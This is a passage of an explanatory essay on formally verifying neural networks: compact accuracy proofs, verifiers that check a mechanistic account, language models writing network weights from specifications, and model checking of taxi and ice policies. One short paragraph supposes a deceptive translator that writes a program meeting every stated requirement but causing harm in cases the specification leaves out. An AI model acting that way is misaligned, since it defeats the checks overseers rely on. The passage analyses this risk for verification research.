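Take a list with largest number m, last number q, and two other numbers a and b. Pick any wrong answer. For each number i in the list, let eᵢ be the exponential of its attention score, and let vᵢ be the lead that the wrong answer would have over m if the head attended only to i. Softmax makes the attention on i proportional to eᵢ, so the wrong answer's actual lead is an average of the vᵢ, weighted by the eᵢ. The model rejects the wrong answer exactly if

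S(a, b) = e_m v_m + e_q v_q + e_a v_a + e_b v_b < 0.

The sum for the mixed list is halfway between the sums for two simpler lists, one with a twice and one with b twice:

S(a, b) = ½S(a, a) + ½S(b, b).

If the model rejects the wrong answer on both simpler lists, it also rejects it on the mixed one. This simplified version ignores the order of the numbers, while the full proof assumes the worst order. The proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers and the square of the list's length. For lists of 20 numbers, it took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

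#### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. One runs every input, one is the proof just described, and the other 100 are shorter still. The table gives four of them, with averages over the models:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
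| Also assume the worst about which small numbers accompany the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound terms that share an input separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can establish by less than five percentage points. Further savings in computation lower that figure more steeply. The models themselves are equally accurate in every row, and only how much of that accuracy the proof can establish changes.

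The difference between the last two rows comes from a problem that also affects separate bounds on a network and a program. Suppose one term equals y and another equals −y + r, where y is between 0 and 10 and r is between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest possible sum is −0.1. Minimising the terms separately gives 0 and −10.1, because it assumes a different y for each. Gross and colleagues first move the part that depends on y from the second term into the first, where it cancels. To use this trick well, they had to know which parts of the model hardly vary with which inputs, which they learned by studying the mechanism.

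The tightness of a bound also depends on how well the account fits the model. Several proof strategies assume that a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", determines the whole table of attention scores. On average, that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Proofs of the same length tend to give tighter bounds for models in which it dominates more.

#### Why a wrong account can't produce a false guarantee

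Each strategy consists of a program C, which reads the weights and returns a number, and a general proof that

C(M′) ≤ the accuracy of M′, for every model M′ of this architecture.

The account of the mechanism helps people choose C, but the general proof doesn't assume that the account is true. If a model worked in an entirely different way, C would return a low lower bound on its accuracy, perhaps zero. The guarantee would still be correct, since accuracy is never below zero, but it would be useless.

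Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, make the account an explicit input. Their verifier V receives the weights θ and an account π, and must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ the accuracy of θ, for every π, true or false.

A verifier that accepted π without checking it would break this rule, because π could contain the claim that the accuracy is 100%. V instead uses π to build an idealised network. For each input, it bounds the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones. It then counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on those inputs, by the margin argument used earlier for ε-equivalence. If π is false, the idealised network will usually be far from the real one, and the count will fall.

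The idealised network is still a translation, and V still measures its error. But a partly accurate translation can support a partial guarantee, so nobody has to accept or reject it as a whole. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it, which would include the output of a learned translator.

Wu and colleagues tested V on 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. An earlier explanation of such networks, based on subsets of rearrangements called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Their explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them. Computing the bound took a third of the time needed to run every input, because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so one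 run establishes its margin for all of them.

The bounds were close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. On inspection, many of the networks with poor bounds did not work as the explanation says. Intervention experiments had been less informative. Wu and colleagues took a network for which the coset explanation cannot be true and repeated some of the experiments that earlier researchers had used to test that explanation. The results pointed in the same direction as before. A bound of zero is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because the explanation might be right and the method of turning it into a proof too loose.

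#### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is unexplained error. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with its main component, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was useless. Multiplying out the matrices would have shown that the errors mostly cancel, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work.

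A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. With many layers this gap multiplies, as it did in BlockCert's theorem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. Those could give much tighter bounds, but an adversary who chose the weights could arrange for the errors to add up.

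The models that find the largest number also lack the ReLU layers that most networks have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a ReLU layer in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The layer approximates an integral by a sum, so it is possible to bound the error without trying every input.

In all of this work, people wrote a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few shared features. The proof would follow each feature through the model separately and bound the resulting error. ReLUs cause much of this error. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to the same unit, the unit outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating them separately gives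 ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the error is too large for a useful bound on the whole model, though bounds on individual feed-forward layers are informative. There is room for improvement, since the strongest feature in an ordinary crosscoder accounts for 30% of the activity at a typical unit, and a change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model.

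#### What a compact proof leaves open

A user of a compact proof has to trust the general argument, which Gross and colleagues proved on paper, and the program that computes the bound. The user also has to trust that rounding makes no difference, which Gross and colleagues left to future work. The user does not have to trust the translator.

The specification in these proofs is average accuracy, which is a weak safety requirement. A bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists without a guarantee. However, the proof reaches its total by showing that the model is right on particular groups of inputs, so a cautious user could rely on the model for those and handle the rest another way. The method can't yet provide useful guarantees for networks that nobody understands in detail, including every large language model.

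### Running the program instead of the network

If the translated program replaces the network, any property proved about the program holds for the system that runs, even if the translation was wrong. For example, Bollig's second network returned 99.98 at (0, −100), where the output was required to be at most 0. The program that returns the larger of the two inputs returns 0 there, so running it instead of the network meets the requirement at that point.

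Tegmark and Omohundro have this arrangement in mind. Under it, an unfaithful translation can make the system less useful, but they expect no such loss. They write that if verified software replicates what a network does, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". This is plausible as a claim about speed, and they cite evidence that conventional methods do better than networks at some basic tasks, such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions.

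The difficult condition is that the software must replicate the network. A program that stores all the weights and multiplies the matrices always meets this condition, but it is exactly as hard to verify as the network. The plan requires a program that is as good as the network and much easier to reason about.

When a task has a known exact rule, an ordinary program that applies the rule may well be better than a trained network. Card numbers, for example, contain a check digit that catches most typing errors. It is calculated with the Luhn algorithm, which a few lines of code can apply without mistakes. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on about ten million examples of valid and invalid card numbers did no better than guessing.

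People use neural networks mostly for tasks where nobody knows such a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro note that trained language translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything humans know how to code, but they offer no experiment on a task of this kind. When Hayes and colleagues replaced some of a language model's attention heads with programs, the model's predictions got worse. Better translators may reduce such losses, but if a network has memorised many unrelated facts, no short program can do everything it does.

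#### More depends on the specification

Unless the translation is faithful, replacing the network with a program also discards the evidence people had about the network. Years of testing and use may have shown that a collision-avoidance network gives sensible advice in situations that no specification mentions, but the program might not. For example, a specification might require that the program never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A program that always advises climbing would satisfy this requirement, but it might send the aircraft into the path of a different one.

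A deceptive translator would have more freedom here than if its program were checked for agreement with the network. It could write a program that satisfies every stated requirement but does harm in cases they don't cover. Reading the program helps if it is short. Otherwise, people are protected only against what the specification rules out, and no proof can show that it covers everything they care about.

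#### Keeping the network behind a check

The network can also stay in service if something checks each output before it takes effect. Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware confirms that an action meets a formal specification before carrying it out. In the simplest version, the system's output is

N(x) if Q(N(x)) is true, and s(x) otherwise,

where Q is the requirement and s is a simple verified program whose output always satisfies Q. The combined system then meets the requirement for any network N, including one that nobody understands. It performs as well as the network wherever the network's own output is acceptable.

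This works only if a machine can evaluate Q quickly and a safe alternative exists. A bank can send a doubtful application to a human, but stopping isn't a safe alternative for an aircraft in flight. For many requirements, nobody can compute Q from the output alone. Whether a proposed molecule is poisonous, for instance, depends on chemistry and biology that the output doesn't contain.

### Writing the weights from a specification

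If people can state the rule exactly, a language model can write a network that follows it, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote its Breakout networks. A checker then compares the network with the rule. Nobody has to recover an algorithm from trained weights, because the language model writes the network from a chosen algorithm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 15 such networks, for tasks that include checking card numbers, finding the day of the week for a date, calculating income tax and detecting check in chess. For each task, a language model received a plain-language description and a fixed architecture, then wrote a short Python program that sets every weight without using training data. The team then tried to prove each network exact in 32-bit floating point, the arithmetic it runs in.

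#### Sums that are exact in any order

The proofs rely on a condition under which rounding never happens. A unit adds up products of weights and inputs, plus a constant. Suppose every term is a whole-number multiple of the same power of two, such as 1/4. Divide each term by that power, so that all the terms become whole numbers, and let M be the sum of their absolute values. If

M ≤ 2²⁴

for every unit and every input in the domain, the network's 32-bit outputs equal its exact outputs, whatever order the hardware adds the terms in.

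To see why, take any set of terms that the hardware might have added so far. Their sum is a whole number, and its absolute value is at most M. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, so there is nothing to round. The result of each layer is again a multiple of a power of two, and the argument repeats for the next layer. (The theorem also limits how large or small the power of two can be, but none of these networks comes near the limits.)

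For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1.25, inputs 3 and 2, and constant 0.25. The terms are 1.5, −2.5 and 0.25, or 6, −10 and 1 in quarters, so M is 17. The earlier sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ has M = 2²⁵ + 1, which is too large.

With this condition, running a network once on every input is a proof for every order of addition. This avoids having to determine the worst order, which Szász and colleagues found so hard. The theorem still requires standard 32-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the faster modes on many graphics processors that round to fewer digits, or some fast convolution methods that compute different intermediate values.

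The team used an error bound similar to Murray's for weights like 0.01, which are not multiples of any convenient power of two. A network that reads Roman numerals has a total error of at most 0.0088. Its answer is a whole number, so rounding the output removes any error under 0.5.

#### Twelve exact networks

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 networks exact on their stated domains, each in about a minute or less. Some of the domains are far too large to enumerate:

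| Network | Domain | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 inputs | Run every input | 4.5 s |
| Internet routing table | All 2³² addresses | Run the 2²⁰ patterns that the weights can distinguish | 23 s |
| Card numbers | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | Track the internal states that can occur | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Compare the weights with a template that is proved correct | Under 1 s |
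| Check in chess | All boards that meet basic rules | SMT solver | 63 s |

The checker for card numbers reads the 16 digits one at a time. After each digit, it records the values that the network's sums could have reached and the running total of the real checksum. Strings with the same record are interchangeable from then on, so the checker keeps only one of them. It found 145 different records for all 10¹⁶ strings.

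The day-of-week network needed a correction first, because the model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. This put every date a day out, so the check found no correct dates. Of the three networks without an exact certificate, the one for income tax is within $1.90 of the right amount for incomes up to $2 million. The other two decode noisy signals and detect motion in noisy images, which no network can do without errors. The team therefore compared them with the best possible statistical rules and found that they did about as well.

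The proofs are also better than tests at finding small faults. The team changed single weights in four of the networks, and 567 of the changes made a network inexact. The exact checks caught all 567, while testing 20,000 random inputs missed 42 (7.4%).

#### Predicting where a network fails

One network finds the length of the shortest path from a starting point to every other point in a graph, where each edge has a length from 1 to 5. It stores a "closeness" c for each point, which is 4,096 at the start and 0 everywhere else. In each round, every point compares its own closeness with the best offer from its neighbours, where an offer is the neighbour's closeness minus the length of the connecting edge. If m is the best offer, the new value is

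ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c),

which equals the larger of c and m, since c is never negative. The team confirmed this for all 17 million pairs of values that can occur. By induction on the number of rounds, the closeness of a point at distance d ends up as 4,096 − d, or 0 if d is larger than 4,096. The network reports 4,096 minus the closeness, so it is right exactly when the distance is at most 4,096. This holds for graphs of any size, provided the network runs for enough rounds.

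The proof therefore predicts where the network will fail. On a path whose edges all have length 5, the 819th point is at distance 4,095 and the 820th at 4,100, so the first error should come at the 820th. If the edges have length 1, it should come at the 4,097th. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote down both predictions before running the network, and both were right. They also predicted that, in 16-bit arithmetic, the network would be wrong from the first step. It has to store 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, but in that range the usual 16-bit format can represent only even numbers.

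The network had passed every earlier test, on graphs of up to 200 points. With edges no longer than 5, distances in such graphs can't exceed 995, so no test of that size could have revealed the limit.

#### Thirty new specifications

To see whether the models were only recalling familiar circuits, the team generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five tax schedules and five invented calendars. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network. It could use Python to calculate constants but not to run the network, and only its first submission counted.

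Twenty-five of the 30 submissions were proved exact for any order of addition. The other five were the tax networks, whose largest errors at whole-dollar incomes were between 7 and 11 cents in the order of addition that the team tested. Only one of these has a proof that its error stays under a dollar in every order. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed on 23 of the 30, or 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code. These counts include tax networks that were within a dollar on the tested run. The results may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of rule, because the types of task were familiar, though the details were new, and the instructions hinted at a useful construction.

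#### What the certificate can't catch

The trusted base includes the checking code and the specification, but not the language model that wrote the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, is "certified just as readily". In their own work, a model wrote the thresholds for the 2024 tax network from memory. They later compared the thresholds with the official figures and all of them matched, but the certificate would not have revealed an error.

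The 30 new specifications raise a similar concern. An AI session from the same model family as the main writer produced the generator, the reference solutions and the scoring program, under human direction. If that session had used the wrong rule for valid check digits, the scoring program would have counted networks that follow the wrong rule as correct.

Users also have to keep their inputs within each network's domain. The calendar network returns a day of the week even for an impossible date, without any warning. The team therefore lists a simple test to run alongside each network, such as checking whether the shortest-path network outputs 4,096, which should be treated as "too far to tell".

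The method does not cover most of the networks people worry about. The team did not certify any transformer, or any network for a task without an exact definition. The paper acknowledges that when a task has an exact definition, ordinary code is usually simpler than a network. Written networks make sense when a device can run only networks, or when a larger system mixes exact and learned parts. The checks take little computation because the written networks use small whole numbers and a tidy structure, which training does not normally produce.

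### Checking a policy in a model of its environment

When a network makes a series of decisions, people may not know the right action in every situation, but they may be able to say what should happen in the end. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Dennis Gross, 2026; not the Gross who worked on compact proofs) uses this kind of requirement. A person describes the environment as a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. A language model then writes a network that chooses the actions. A program called Storm works out every state that the network's choices can lead to and computes the probability that the requirement holds.

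The check involves no translation, because it runs the network itself to find the network's choice in each state. Storm computes the probability from all the reachable states, to within a small numerical error, rather than estimating it from sampled games.

Gross ran two language models three times on each of three environments. In all 18 runs, the first network that passed basic checks for errors achieved the best probability that any policy could. In one environment, however, even a perfect policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 82%, because the agent is crossing slippery ice and moves in its intended direction only a third of the time.

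Another environment has a taxi that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Gross added the safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi never carries a passenger with less than four units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that meets this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network met it although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Gross's procedure then showed the language model examples of the mistakes, and the revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Another revision, based on Storm's result, fixed the problem.

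Both figures are possible because accuracy counts every state equally. The first network made mistakes only in states where they did no harm, including some the taxi never reaches under that policy. For the revised network, a single mistake in a state the taxi always passes through would have been enough to break the requirement. So an average over inputs can be a poor guide to safety even when it covers every state.

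The result depends on what the person asked for. Six taxi networks from the earlier runs had been written only to complete two jobs. All six did so with probability 1, but two of them broke the fuel rule every time. When Gross changed the environment to require three jobs, two of the six never finished the third. Neither failure contradicts the original guarantee, which covered completing two jobs but not keeping a fuel reserve.

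The trusted base also includes the description of the environment. If a real taxi used more fuel in heavy traffic than the description allows, Storm's probabilities would not apply to it. The method can check trained networks as well as written ones because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. The number of states limits the method, and there were at most 16,496 in these experiments.
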